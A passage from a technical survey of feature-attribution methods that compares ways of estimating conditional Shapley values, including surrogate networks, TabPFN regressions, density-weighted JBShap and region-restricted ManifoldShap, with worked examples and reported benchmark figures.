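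Incomes are not normally distributed, so Aas and colleagues also proposed a version based on a copula, which describes how features depend on one another separately from their individual distributions. This version replaces each value with the standard normal value at the same percentile, so an income at the 90th percentile becomes 1.28. It then samples the unknown features on this scale using the Gaussian formulas and converts them back to their original units. The Gaussian assumption now applies only to the dependence between features. Neither version directly handles categorical features such as occupation.

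Generative methods make weaker assumptions. One method fits a decision tree for each coalition to group training cases by their known features, then samples the unknown features from the group that $x$ falls into. Frye and colleagues instead trained a single neural model for all coalitions. An encoder compresses a complete case into a few numbers, and a decoder turns them back into a case. A second encoder receives only the known features, with −1 in place of the others, and learns to match the first encoder's output for the complete case. Decoding samples from the second encoder gives complete cases that should agree with the known values.

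Yeh and colleagues trained such a model on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and found that it altered parts of the picture it had been given, such as the colour of a bird or a dog's right ear. Pasting the original pixels back in restores the known values but produces a spliced picture, which conditioning was supposed to avoid.

### Surrogate networks and the return of exact matching

The second group of methods trains a regression model on the known features, with the original model's outputs as targets. This works because the conditional average is the best guess at $f(x)$ under squared error. These methods need either a separate regression for each coalition or a single surrogate $g$ that accepts any coalition. Frye and colleagues trained a surrogate network by repeatedly picking a case and a random coalition, masking the unknown features with −1, and penalizing the squared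 gap $(f(x) - g(x_S))^2$.

The same squared gap, measured on new cases, can be used to score any estimator. Part of the gap is the output's variance among matching cases, which no estimator can remove. The score can therefore be used to rank estimators, but usually not to tell how close the best one is to the truth. The drug survey is an exception because it allows exact matching, which scored 0.0436. The surrogate scored 0.0441, the generative model 0.0536 and the marginal rule 0.0634. The surrogate also beat the generative model on the abalone, census and handwritten-digit data.

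Yeh and colleagues object that a surrogate with enough flexibility ends up doing exact matching. The proof of their Proposition 1 is short. Fix a coalition $S$ and a set of known values. All training cases that share those values look identical to the surrogate, so it must give them a single output $c$. Their contribution to the training loss is

$$\sum_{i:\,x^i_S = x_S} \bigl(f(x^i) - c\bigr)^2,$$

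and the $c$ that minimizes it is the average of $f$ over those cases. If the surrogate is flexible enough to choose $c$ separately for every coalition and every set of values, minimizing the whole loss gives exactly the exact-matching estimate. When each value is unique, the surrogate learns to output $f(x)$ as soon as it knows any one feature, and every feature gets the same credit.

Convergence to exact matching is a serious problem only where matches are scarce. For the drug survey, exact matching gives good estimates, so the surrogate should converge to it. For continuous features, the surrogate needs regularization, which is any restriction on training that makes it less likely to memorize single cases, such as a penalty on large weights or early stopping. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that a strongly regularized surrogate may not converge to exact matching.

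Testing the surrogate on new cases can show whether it was regularized enough. A surrogate that has memorized its training data has a training loss of zero. Suppose that, for a new case, it copies the output of the training case with the closest known values. The copied output and the new case's output are then roughly two independent draws from the same conditional distribution, so their expected squared difference is twice the conditional variance. Predicting the true conditional average would give an expected squared error equal to the conditional variance. Frye and colleagues chose their network's size and learning rate by the loss on held-out cases, which penalizes this kind of memorization.

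Checking a surrogate on held-out cases does little to catch errors at outliers, because few of those cases are outliers. Yeh and colleagues ran their three-feature example with a surrogate that averages over nearby training cases. Even with 100,000 cases, $x_3$, which the model ignores, received more credit than the average of the two features the model uses. This happens because the values 3 and −3 have other cases nearby and 10 does not. If the surrogate handles the first two correctly but treats $x_3 = 10$ as identifying the case, then $v(\{1\}) = v(\{2\}) = 30$ and $v(\{3\}) = 60$, and the credits are 15, 15 and 30. Sampling from a smoothed version of the data brought the credit of $x_3$ close to zero once there were more than 10,000 cases, while the marginal rule needed only ten cases. The same problem can arise with any value that has no close neighbours in the data, even one less extreme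 than 10, which is ten standard deviations from the mean.

### Comparing the estimators

Olsen and colleagues ran the first thorough comparison of estimation methods that they knew of. They simulated eight normally distributed features so that they could calculate the true credits, with 1,000 training cases and correlations of up to 0.9 between neighbouring features. The Gaussian and copula methods were usually the most accurate when the features were correlated, as expected, since the data met their assumptions. When the features followed a skewed distribution with heavy tails, the Gaussian method did worse, and a generative model was generally the second most accurate, after the method that assumed the right distribution.

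Marginal sampling was often the worst method when the features were strongly dependent. But it did relatively better when Olsen and colleagues cut the training data to 100 cases, probably because that is too few to model the dependence well.

The sampling methods are slow because they run the model so many times. Explaining 250 cases with 250 samples for each of the 254 coalitions takes 15,875,000 runs. For one model, the Gaussian method took 37 minutes of processor time. Separate regressions using projection pursuit, a flexible, smooth method, took under two minutes to train and then half a second to explain all 250 cases.

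On real data, the best regression method was often one of the same type as the model it was explaining. For a random forest that rated red wines, separate random forests scored 0.071 and the Gaussian method 0.118. A surrogate network like Frye and colleagues' did worse than the marginal rule, scoring 0.170 against 0.145 on the wine data and 0.085 against 0.041 on census data. But in Frye and colleagues' own census experiment, the surrogate beat marginal sampling, so a surrogate's performance evidently depends a lot on the model it explains and on how it is trained.

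Separate regressions don't have this problem, but fourteen census features required training 16,382 of them, which took 35 days of processor time with boosted decision trees. Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, avoid this training by using TabPFN, a neural network that its developers had already trained on more than 100 million synthetic tables. TabPFN takes a whole training table as input and predicts the outcome for new rows in a single pass. For each coalition, Olsen and Christensen gave it only the columns in $S$, with the explained model's outputs as the outcome. The earlier training presumably also acts as regularization, since the network has learned which relationships are typical in tables.

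They used the data and models from the 2023 comparison to test it against the marginal rule, neighbour weighting, parametric and generative samplers, and both kinds of regression. The table gives the lowest error among six versions of TabPFN and the time taken by the fastest version that reached it.

| Dataset | Features | Marginal rule | Best earlier method | TabPFN, one run per coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
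| Abalone without sex | 7 | 8.679 | 1.169 (projection pursuit, 2 minutes) | 1.135 (2 minutes) |
| Abalone | 8 | 9.144 | 1.180 (generative model, 12 hours) | 1.142 (4 minutes) |
| Diabetes | 10 | 0.196 | 0.126 (linear regression, 2 seconds) | 0.125 (12 minutes) |
| Red wine | 11 | 0.145 | 0.071 (random forests, 9 hours) | 0.129 (29 minutes) |
| Census income | 14 | 0.041 | 0.026 (boosted trees, 35 days) | 0.029 (11 hours) |

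The times are not strictly comparable, because TabPFN ran on a graphics card and the others on ordinary processors. Still, taking 11 hours instead of 35 days makes conditional values practical for some datasets.

On the wine data, TabPFN's error was 82% higher than that of random forests. Neighbour weighting, the copula method and the generative models also beat it, and some versions of TabPFN did no better than the marginal rule. Olsen and Christensen's abstract says that where TabPFN loses, it is "only marginally worse than the best method", which is fair for the census data but not for the wine data. The model being explained in the wine example is a random forest, whose output changes in jumps, and TabPFN seems to suit smooth models better.

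TabPFN worked poorly as a single surrogate when Olsen and Christensen simply marked the unknown features as missing. On the seven-feature abalone data, one version had an error of 6.501 this way and 1.137 with separate runs. They suspect this is because TabPFN's synthetic training tables rarely had entire columns missing. Including masked cases in the input table reduced the error to about 1.2, but the 50,000-row limit on that table left few examples of each coalition.

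### Confidence intervals for conditional importance

None of these scores measures the uncertainty of a particular credit. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) provides confidence intervals, but for a feature's importance across the whole population rather than for one person's explanation. This importance is based on the average squared gap between $f(X)$ and the conditional average given $X_S$, computed for each coalition $S$. The gap shrinks from the variance of the model's output when no features are known to zero when all are known. The Shapley formula divides the total reduction among the features, so each feature's importance is its share of the variance.

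To estimate importance, Gnasso splits the data into three parts and explains the cases in each part with a copula fitted to the other two. Each conditional average comes from 20 random samples. Squaring the gap between the output and one noisy average would overstate the true squared gap, so the method forms two averages from ten samples each and multiplies their gaps from the output. Because the noise in the two averages is independent, it cancels in expectation. The importance estimate is the mean of these products over all cases, and its confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side.

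Under certain assumptions, Gnasso proves that the probability that an interval contains the true importance approaches 95% as the number of cases $n$ grows. The features must be continuous, with a density that stays above some positive level on a bounded region. The error in the estimated dependence must shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$, and so must the model's error if the model is also an estimate. The quantity averaged over cases must have a positive, finite variance. If the copula has the wrong form, the interval centres on the wrong value, and Gnasso bounds the resulting bias by a constant times the square root of a standard measure of the mismatch.

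In simulations with 500 cases and five independent normal features, the intervals contained the true importance between 91% and 96% of the time. Normal features are unbounded, so this result goes slightly beyond what the theorem guarantees. When two features had a correlation of 0.9, coverage for those two fell to 73% and 68%. Coverage got worse with more data, falling to 46% for the first feature with 2,000 cases.

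Gnasso attributes this to near-collinearity, which makes the conditional distributions hard to estimate, but sampling error in the feature orders is a simpler explanation that fits the numbers. The model is $f = 2x_1 + x_2 + x_3$, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ are correlated. Learning $x_1$ before $x_2$ removes 8.41 of the variance, while learning it afterwards removes only 0.76. The true importance is the average of the two, 4.585. Gnasso's program estimates this average from 30 random orders of the features. If all cases in each of the three parts share the same 30 orders, there are only 90 orders in total, and the random choice of orders adds an error with a standard deviation of $3.825/\sqrt{90} \approx 0.40$. Adding cases doesn't reduce this error, and the reported standard error doesn't include it.

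Combining this error with the reported one gives predictions close to what Gnasso found:

| Cases | Reported standard error | Actual spread | Predicted spread | Actual coverage | Predicted coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 76% | 75% |
| 1,000 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 62% | 63% |
| 2,000 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 46% | 51% |

It also explains why coverage was good for independent features, whose average contribution doesn't depend on the order. Gnasso notes that the error from sampling orders becomes negligible only with about as many orders as cases. Five features have only 120 possible orders, so the program could use all of them. Until someone repeats the simulation with all 120, the poor coverage is weak evidence that strong correlation itself makes the method fail.

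A wrong copula also lowered coverage, to 80% and 88% for two features whose dependence was strongest at low values, although the shortage of orders may have contributed here too. Even a perfect interval would not show that the model uses a feature. In another simulation, the model ignored a feature that had a correlation of 0.8 with one it used. The ignored feature's interval excluded zero in all 60 runs, as it should for conditional values.

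### How estimation error affects the guarantees

With the exact distribution, two models that agree wherever there are data have the same conditional credits. An estimated distribution may put some probability where there are no data. Take the two binary features that are always equal, and suppose that an estimator, given one of them, assigns probability $\varepsilon$ to the other being different. At $(1,1)$ the credits become

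$$\phi_1 = \frac14 + \frac{\varepsilon(a-b)}{2}, \qquad \phi_2 = \frac14 - \frac{\varepsilon(a-b)}{2},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are again the model's outputs at the impossible inputs $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the model $10x_2 - 9x_1$ gets credits of −0.225 and 0.725 instead of 1/4 each. If the outputs are probabilities, $a-b$ lies between −1 and 1 and neither credit can move by more than 0.025. A good sampler thus gives useful protection for a classifier's probabilities, but much less for a model whose outputs have no limits.

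Exact matching and regression also keep the guarantee, because they use the model's outputs only at recorded cases. Two models that agree on those cases therefore get the same estimates, provided any regression is trained the same way. The estimates may still be wrong for both models. A user also has to trust the surrogate. Yeh and colleagues altered one so that, where data were rare, it lowered its output according to the recorded value for sex. The altered surrogate matched the original on more than 99% of the data, and its squared error was no worse.

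More generally, if every estimated $v(S)$ is within $\delta$ of the truth, every credit is within $2\delta$, because a credit is a weighted average of differences between two values of $v$. If $v(\emptyset)$ and $v(N)$ are right, the credits add up to the right total even when the other estimates are poor, so checking the total can't detect errors in those estimates. The usual score averages over cases and coalitions, so it doesn't give $\delta$ either. An estimator with an excellent score can still give most of the credit to a feature the model ignores when the case is unusual, and unusual cases are often the ones people want explained.

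## Multiplying the model's output by the data density

Estimating conditional averages requires a separate distribution for every set of known values, but the joint density is a single function that covers every complete record, including spliced ones. Yeh and colleagues fill in the unknown features from a baseline, run the model on the spliced record and multiply the output by the record's density. Outputs for records that almost never occur therefore have almost no weight.

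Joint Baseline Shapley (JBShap) guarantees similar credits for two models that differ only slightly where data are common, even if they differ a lot where data are rare. Conditional values lack this guarantee. However, JBShap's credits divide up the change in the product of the model's output and the data density, and this product can behave very differently from the output.

### The definition

Let $x'$ be the baseline and $p$ the density of the data, or the probability if the features take only a few values. JBShap uses

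$$v(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})\,p(x_S, x'_{\bar S}).$$

This is the plain baseline rule applied to the product $f \cdot p$, so the credits add up to $f(x)p(x) - f(x')p(x')$.

Take the two binary features that are always equal, with outputs 0 at $(0,0)$, 1 at $(1,1)$, and $a$ and $b$ at the impossible inputs $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. With the baseline $(0,0)$, the values for the input $(1,1)$ are

$$v(\emptyset)=0\cdot\tfrac12=0,\quad v(\{1\})=a\cdot 0=0,\quad v(\{2\})=b\cdot 0=0,\quad v(\{1,2\})=1\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac12.$$

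Each feature gets 1/4, whatever the values of $a$ and $b$. The plain baseline rule gives $(1+a-b)/2$ and $(1+b-a)/2$, so the weighting removes the influence of the impossible inputs. But the model's output rises by 1 between the baseline and $(1,1)$, while the JBShap credits add up to only 1/2, the change in $f \cdot p$.

The conditional credits in this example are also 1/4 each, but only because the two possible inputs are equally common. If $(1,1)$ has probability 0.1 and $(0,0)$ has 0.9, the conditional credits rise to 0.45 each, because an output of 1 is now far above the average. The JBShap credits fall to 0.05 each, because $(1,1)$ is now rare.

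The equal split says nothing about the model either. Whenever every splice has zero density, only the empty and full coalitions can have non-zero values, and each of the $d$ features gets

$$\phi_i = \frac{f(x)p(x) - f(x')p(x')}{d}.$$

Exact matching led to the same kind of equal split when no two cases shared a value.

Yeh and colleagues also define a version that averages over baselines, RJBShap (the R is for "random"):

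$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{X'}\bigl[f(x_S, X'_{\bar S})\,p(x_S, X'_{\bar S})\bigr],$$

where the analyst chooses the distribution of the baseline $X'$. If all baselines are equally likely, this is the conditional value function multiplied by $p(x_S)$, the density of the known values, and by a constant. A conditional average requires dividing by $p(x_S)$, which is hard to compute because it means summing the joint density over all the unknown features. Leaving out the division saves that work and also makes the robustness guarantee possible.

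### Strong T-robustness

The conditional rule's guarantee applies to models that agree wherever there are data. It is weak when features are normally distributed, because their support is the whole space and the guarantee then applies only to models that agree almost everywhere.

Yeh and colleagues give a counterexample in which even conditional values are sensitive to rare inputs. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent standard normal features and let the first model be $f_1 = x_1$. A second model, $f_2$, adds 1,000 to this output when $x_2$ is extremely close to 5. Only about three cases in ten million have an $x_2$ above 5. At the input $(0,5)$, switching from $f_1$ to $f_2$ raises the conditional value of knowing $x_2$ from 0 to 1,000, because the change affects every case with $x_2 = 5$. The plain baseline value rises by the same amount.

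To rule this out, they call a value function strongly T-robust if, for some fixed number $T$,

$$|f_1(z)-f_2(z)|\,p(z) \le e \ \text{ for every input } z \quad\Longrightarrow\quad |v_1(S)-v_2(S)| \le Te \ \text{ for every } S.$$

The models may differ more where inputs are rarer. With $e = 0.01$, they may differ by 0.1 where the density is 0.1 and by 10,000 where it is $10^{-6}$. In the counterexample, the density near $x_2 = 5$ is at most about $6 \times 10^{-7}$, so $e$ is about 0.0006. A change of 1,000 in the value function would then require a $T$ of about 1.7 million. Moving the altered strip further out requires an even larger $T$, so no fixed $T$ is enough.

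JBShap satisfies the condition with $T = 1$. Each $v(S)$ is the output at one input times the density there, so switching from $f_1$ to $f_2$ changes it by $|f_1 - f_2|\,p$ at that input, which is at most $e$. Averaging over baselines cannot raise this bound. Each credit therefore changes by at most $2e$.

If a model's outputs are unbounded, a change at a rare input can still be larger than $e/p(z)$, and the condition does not cover it. Probabilities can differ by at most 1, so for them the guarantee covers any change where the density is below $e$.

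No method that explains $f$ itself at every input can meet this condition when the density has no positive lower bound. If $v(N) = f(x)$, as with the marginal and conditional rules, then changing the model by $C$ only at $x$ also changes $v(N)$ by $C$. The condition holds with $e = C\,p(x)$, so $T$ must be at least $1/p(x)$. For a normal distribution, $1/p(x)$ grows without bound as $x$ moves away from the mean.

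ManifoldShap can avoid this problem by explaining only inputs above some density. JBShap explains every input but replaces $f(x)$ with $f(x)p(x)$. Dividing its credits by $p(x)$ afterwards would restore $f(x)$ as the value of the full coalition, but the bound on the value function would become $e/p(x)$, which is no better than before.

### The uniqueness theorem

Strong T-robustness is one of seven axioms that Yeh and colleagues propose for value functions. They prove that $f \cdot p$ is the only value function that satisfies all seven. The other six are:

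- Linearity: a weighted sum of models has the same weighted sum of values, and so does a weighted sum of densities.
- Symmetry: if the model, the density, the input and the baseline all treat two features alike, adding either one to a coalition gives the same value.
- Dummy player: a feature that affects neither the model nor the density adds nothing.
- Null player: the value of the empty coalition depends only on the output and density at the baseline.
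- Set relevance: $v(S)$ depends only on inputs that share the known values.
- Efficiency: $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$ equals $f(x)p(x) - f(x')p(x')$.

The proof first fixes the features in $S$ at their values in $x$, in both the model and the density. Set relevance ensures that this doesn't change $v(S)$. The resulting functions don't depend on the features in $S$, so the dummy axiom makes $v(S)$ equal to $v(\emptyset)$ for these functions. The null axiom makes that value depend only on the functions' values at the baseline, which are the original output and density at $(x_S, x'_{\bar S})$. So $v(S)$ is a function $G$ of these two numbers. Linearity means that doubling either number doubles $G$, so $G$ is a constant times their product, and efficiency sets the constant to 1.

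The efficiency axiom already assumes much of the conclusion, because it requires the credits to add up to a change in $f \cdot p$. The proof needs this axiom only for the constant and doesn't use robustness. The linearity step has a gap, because a density must integrate to 1, so twice a density isn't a density. The paper's appendix states the linearity axiom more carefully and allows only mixtures, whose weights add up to 1.

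If the rest of the proof stands, mixtures alone leave a family of possible value functions, $f \cdot (c_0 + c_1 p)$, which includes the plain baseline rule ($c_0 = 1$, $c_1 = 0$). Robustness eliminates that rule because a permitted model change of $e/p$ would change the value by $e(c_0/p + c_1)$, which grows without bound as $p$ approaches zero unless $c_0 = 0$. So either efficiency or robustness has to rule out explaining $f$, and someone who wants $f$ explained has little reason to accept either one in this form.

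### Credit for the density

The dummy axiom guarantees a feature zero credit only if the feature affects neither the model's output nor the density. A feature that the model ignores can therefore receive credit for making a record more or less common.

Features get non-zero credit even when the model outputs 1 for everyone. In the binary example with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the product $f \cdot p$ falls from 0.9 at the baseline to 0.1 at $(1,1)$, and each feature gets −0.4. Adding a constant to any model's output adds a multiple of these credits to its explanation. A feature in a weather model could therefore get positive credit in one temperature scale and negative credit in another, even though the forecasts are equivalent.

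The product has a more natural meaning for classifiers. If $f(x)$ is the true probability of an outcome given the features, $f(x)p(x)$ is the joint density of the outcome and the features, as Yeh and colleagues point out. That density may be worth explaining, but it isn't the prediction. With ordinary Shapley values, each feature's credits for "will default" and "will not default" are equal in size and opposite in sign. In the example with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, however, JBShap gives each feature 0.05 for the first outcome and −0.45 for the second.

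Taufiq and colleagues made the objection vivid with a model built to cancel the density. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent standard normal features and let $f = \exp(x_1^2/2)$. Then

$$f(x)\,p(x) = e^{x_1^2/2}\cdot\frac{1}{2\pi}e^{-(x_1^2+x_2^2)/2} = \frac{1}{2\pi}e^{-x_2^2/2}.$$

The model depends only on $x_1$, but the product of its output and the data density depends only on $x_2$, so the averaged version gives $x_1$ no credit at any input. In all 500 cases for which the values were computed, $x_2$ ranked as the most important feature.

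This model is peculiar because its average output is infinite, so its marginal Shapley values are undefined. But JBShap also misattributes credit for $f = \exp(x_1^2/4)$, whose average output is finite. With the baseline $(0,0)$ and the input $(1,1)$, the model's output rises from 1 to about 1.28, entirely because of $x_1$. JBShap nevertheless gives $x_1$ a negative value, −0.028, and gives $x_2$, which the model ignores, a value about twice as negative, −0.056.

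The same problem appears in a simple linear model when the case is unusual. Yeh and colleagues' three-feature example, $f = 10x_1 - 10x_2$ at $(3,-3,10)$, shows this. With the exact density and a baseline of zeros, any record with $x_3 = 10$ is so improbable that $f \cdot p$ is practically zero. The credits for the three features are in the ratio 1 : 1 : −2 and add up to almost nothing. In their test on this example, Yeh and colleagues count any credit of zero or less for $x_3$ as ideal. That standard makes sense for a method that might wrongly credit $x_3$ for the high output, but this explanation still gives the largest credit in absolute value to a feature that the model never uses.

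Correlated features also cause errors. For the model $f = x_1$ with two normal features and a correlation of 0.85, Taufiq and colleagues found that the averaged version of the density-weighted values ranked $x_2$ first in about 20% of cases, even though the model does not use $x_2$. Conditional values did so in more than 30%.

It did much worse with 50 features with pairwise correlations of 0.9. The model equalled $x_1$ on 99.9% of the data, but the averaged version ranked $x_1$ first for only 13.1% of cases, even with the exact density. A rough density estimate gave 17.5% and a much better one gave 10.0%. Since improving the density estimate did not help, the weighting itself seems to cause the problem.

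### Rescaling a feature

Density also depends on each feature's units. Converting income from dollars to thousands of dollars makes the density 1,000 times higher everywhere, so all the credits grow by the same factor and their proportions stay the same.

A nonlinear conversion changes the proportions. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, explain that density rises where a conversion pushes points together and falls where it spreads them apart. For an invertible conversion $h$, the new density is

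$$p_{\text{new}}(h(x)) = \frac{p(x)}{|\det J_h(x)|},$$

where the determinant measures how much $h$ stretches the space around $x$. Converting income to its logarithm multiplies the density by the income itself. Relative to a person who earns 20,000 dollars, a person who earns 200,000 thus gets ten times as much weight as before, although nothing about either person or the model has changed.

The conversion can change which feature receives all the credit. In the earlier example, $f = \exp(x_1^2/2)$, we can replace each feature with its percentile and adjust the model so that every person gets the same prediction as before. The percentiles of independent features are spread evenly over a square, so the density is 1 throughout it and $f \cdot p$ equals $f$. For the input $(1,1)$ and baseline $(0,0)$ in the original units, the JBShap credits change from 0 for $x_1$ and −0.063 for $x_2$ to 0.649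 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$.

Plain baseline values don't change under such a conversion, provided that the analyst also converts the baseline. Marginal and conditional values don't change either, because both average the outputs for the same people or the same splices. The dependence on units therefore comes from using density as a weight.

*Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (Kasieczka, Mastandrea et al., 2022) describes the same difficulty in particle physics, where researchers look for unusual collisions where the density is low. The paper points out that changing coordinates doesn't affect the ratio of two densities, because it multiplies both by the same factor. This matters for JBShap because the usual way of estimating its density produces a ratio.

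### Estimating the density with a classifier

Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2010), in *Noise-contrastive estimation*, introduced a way to estimate a density by training a classifier to tell real data from artificial noise. If the classifier sees equal numbers of both, the ideal output for a record is the probability that it is real,

$$c(x) = \frac{p(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p(x) = q(x)\,\frac{c(x)}{1-c(x)},$$

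where $q$ is the density of the noise. For example, an output of 0.9 means that the record is nine times as common in the data as in the noise.

Yeh and colleagues create noise by taking a real case, choosing a random set of features to keep and replacing the others with baseline values, so the classifier trains on the same kinds of splices that JBShap uses. They treat $q$ as a constant, arguing that every choice of features to replace is equally likely, and use $c/(1-c)$ as the density, up to a constant factor.

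But $q$ isn't constant in the binary example. A real $(0,0)$ always produces the noise record $(0,0)$, while a real $(1,1)$ produces each of the four records equally often. A noise record is therefore $(0,0)$ with probability 5/8 and each of the other three with probability 1/8. An ideal classifier would give ratios of 0.8 at $(0,0)$ and 4 at $(1,1)$, so $(1,1)$ would look five times as common as $(0,0)$, although the two are equally common in the real data.

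The robustness proof still works with this ratio in place of $p$, because it uses no special property of densities. The resulting guarantee bounds the effect of model changes that are small after multiplication by the estimated weight. If the estimate assigns a large weight to a record that never occurs, the guarantee doesn't protect against changes to the model's output on that record.

Yeh and colleagues also keep the classifier's output between 0.01 and 0.99 for numerical stability, so the largest possible weight is 9,801 times the smallest. True densities can differ by far more, as in the earlier example of two correlated normal features. The limit hardly matters for a model that outputs probabilities, but a huge output at an impossible input could still influence the explanation.

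The estimate is also unreliable when the noise is very unlike the data. *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (2020) calls a large gap between the two distributions a "density chasm". The estimated ratios were often severely inaccurate when the gap, on a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, exceeded roughly 20 nats. In a simple one-dimensional test, each time the sample size was multiplied by a constant factor, the error fell by only a constant amount. *Classification Diffusion Models* (2024) notes that the method fails for photographs when the noise is pure static. Partly masked photographs are closer to real ones than static is, but a classifier may still distinguish them from real ones very easily.

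### Tests on census records and photographs

Yeh and colleagues tested robustness on US census data with a network that predicts income and is biased by sex. They compared it with an altered network that made the same prediction for over 99% of test cases but treated sex differently where data were rare. For each method, they averaged the credits over 100 people and rescaled them so their absolute values added to 1.

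In the altered network, the credit that the plain and averaged baseline methods gave to sex fell sharply and became negative. Conditional values fell by more than half. JBShap and its averaged version gave sex only slightly less credit than before. The JBShap results varied little over five splits of the data, with a standard deviation below 0.01 for every feature.

This supports the guarantee in the situation Yeh and colleagues designed it for. The fall in conditional values is harder to interpret, since Frye and colleagues found similar conditional values before and after altering their own census network. One of the two conditional methods here sampled using the classifier's density estimate, which never falls to zero, so its average included outputs at very rare inputs. For the other, Yeh and colleagues altered the surrogate network rather than the model. Neither result shows that exact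 conditional values would have fallen as much.

They also explained an image classifier for 50 of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Training the density classifier took 74 seconds, about a fortieth of the 2,976 seconds needed to train the conditional method's surrogate network. But explaining one photograph took about 1,800 seconds with either method, so the time saved in training was less than the time needed to explain two photographs. The saving would grow with a larger training set.

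The problem of splices with almost no density also arises with photographs. Yeh and colleagues observed that $v(S)$ is very small when many pixels are missing, so they set it to zero whenever fewer than 80% of the pixels were known. The resulting explanations concentrated on smaller areas than the other explanations did, such as an alligator's head instead of its whole body.

To compare the methods, they removed pixels from 50 photographs, starting with the pixels given the most credit, and measured how quickly the model's output fell, both on its own and multiplied by the estimated density. A smaller area under the curve means a faster fall.

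| Method | Area for output times density | Area for output alone |
|---|---|---|
| JBShap | 0.207 | 0.549 |
| Plain baseline | 0.270 | 0.504 |
| Conditional, by surrogate | 0.348 | 0.556 |

JBShap and the plain baseline method each did best on the quantity they explain, which is the product for JBShap and the output for the baseline method. Yeh and colleagues also removed random sets of pixels and checked whether removing sets with more total credit caused larger drops. The rank correlation was weak for all three methods, at 0.182 for JBShap, 0.132 for the plain baseline method and 0.119 for the conditional one.

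For someone who wants to know which pixels affect the classifier's output, the score of 0.504 against 0.549 favours the plain baseline method. But the deletion test runs the model on photographs with missing pixels, the kind of unrealistic input that the density weighting is meant to discount. A method that relies on the model's behaviour on such input has an advantage in the test, whether or not that behaviour is relevant to real photographs.

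## Limiting model evaluations to a chosen region

JBShap explains the product of output and density because it uses the density as a weight. Taufiq and colleagues use the density only to decide which records to include. Their method, ManifoldShap, fills in the unknown features as the interventional rule does, discards every resulting record outside a chosen region $Z$, and averages the model's outputs over the rest.

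The model's outputs outside $Z$ then cannot affect the explanation, however extreme they are. But discarding records makes the unknown features depend on the known ones again, so a feature that the model does not use can receive credit, as under the conditional rule.

### The definition and the calculation

The value function is

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S),\ X \in Z\bigr].$$

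The analyst first sets the known features, then restricts the resulting records to $Z$. The case $x$ must lie in $Z$, and for every coalition the filled-in records must have a nonzero chance of lying in $Z$.

Let $q_S$ be the density of the filled-in records, and let $1_Z$ equal 1 inside $Z$ and 0 outside. To restrict the distribution to $Z$, set its density to zero outside and divide the remainder by the probability of landing in $Z$, so that the total is 1 again. Averaging $f$ over this distribution gives a ratio of two interventional averages:

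$$v(S) = \int f(y)\,\frac{q_S(y)\,1_Z(y)}{P(X \in Z \mid do(X_S = x_S))}\,dy = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f(X)\,1_Z(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)]}{\mathbb{E}[1_Z(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)]}.$$

The numerator looks like the averaged version of JBShap with $1_Z$ in place of the density. Because of the division, $v(S)$ is still an average of model outputs, and $v(N)$ is $f(x)$.

When setting one input leaves the others unchanged, the standard marginal program needs only a small addition. The program overwrites the known features in each background row, checks whether the resulting record lies in $Z$, and averages the model's outputs over the records that do. If the check is a classifier whose score $\hat g$ runs from 0 to 1, the estimate is the sum of $f\hat g$ over the rows divided by the sum of $\hat g$.

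When there are too many features to go through every coalition, Taufiq and colleagues draw random orders of the features. For each order, the program draws records until one lands in $Z$ with feature $i$ known, does the same with feature $i$ unknown, and takes the difference between the two outputs. The average difference is an unbiased estimate of the feature's credit.

They say the method needs no more computation than interventional values, apart from training the classifier. This doesn't account for the discarded draws. If 92% of splices fall outside $Z$, as in an example below, a background set of 1,000 rows leaves only about 80 outputs to average.

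For the two binary features that are always equal, let $Z$ contain the two possible inputs, $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. At $(1,1)$, fixing $x_1 = 1$ and drawing $x_2$ gives $(1,1)$ half the time and $(1,0)$ the other half, and the method discards $(1,0)$. So $v(\{1\}) = 1$, and likewise $v(\{2\}) = 1$. Since $v(\emptyset) = 1/2$, each feature gets 1/4, which equals its conditional credit, whatever the model outputs at the impossible inputs.

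The two methods give the same result here because each known value leaves only one acceptable value for the other feature. When several values are acceptable, the conditional rule weights them by how often they occur with the known values, while ManifoldShap weights them by how often they occur overall.

Suppose the features in the example are instead equal 90% of the time, so that $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ each have probability 0.45 and the other two inputs 0.05 each, and let $f = x_1$. The conditional credit of $x_2$ at $(1,1)$ is 0.2. If $Z$ contains all four inputs, ManifoldShap gives $x_2$ zero credit. Raising the threshold for $Z$ just above 0.05 excludes the two rare inputs, and $x_2$ then gets 0.25, more than its conditional credit.

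### Choosing the region

The simplest region contains every input whose density exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

$$D_\tau = \{x : p(x) > \tau\}.$$

A sensible value of $\tau$ depends on the dataset, since densities vary widely with the number and scale of the features. Taufiq and colleagues therefore let the analyst choose a share of probability $\alpha$, such as 99.9%, and set $\tau$ to the highest value at which the region still holds that share. In practice, the analyst estimates the density at each held-out case and sets $\tau$ to the matching percentile of those estimates.

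No region that holds at least as much probability as this one has a smaller volume. A region that leaves out part of this one must make up the lost probability from inputs whose density is at or below the threshold, where the same amount of probability takes up at least as much volume.

Fixing the share of probability also avoids part of JBShap's dependence on units. Converting dollars to thousands of dollars leaves the same people in the region, but a nonlinear conversion can still change who is included. For example, for two independent standard normal features, the region that holds 99.9% of the probability is a disc of radius 3.7. Converting both features to percentiles makes the density uniform over a square, so any density threshold keeps either the whole square or nothing.

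The density has to be estimated. One option is kernel density estimation, which places a small bump of probability at each training case and adds the bumps up. Its mean squared error shrinks in proportion to $n^{-4/(4+d)}$ for $n$ cases and $d$ features. Halving the error takes about 2.8 times as much data with two features and about 11,600 times as much with fifty.

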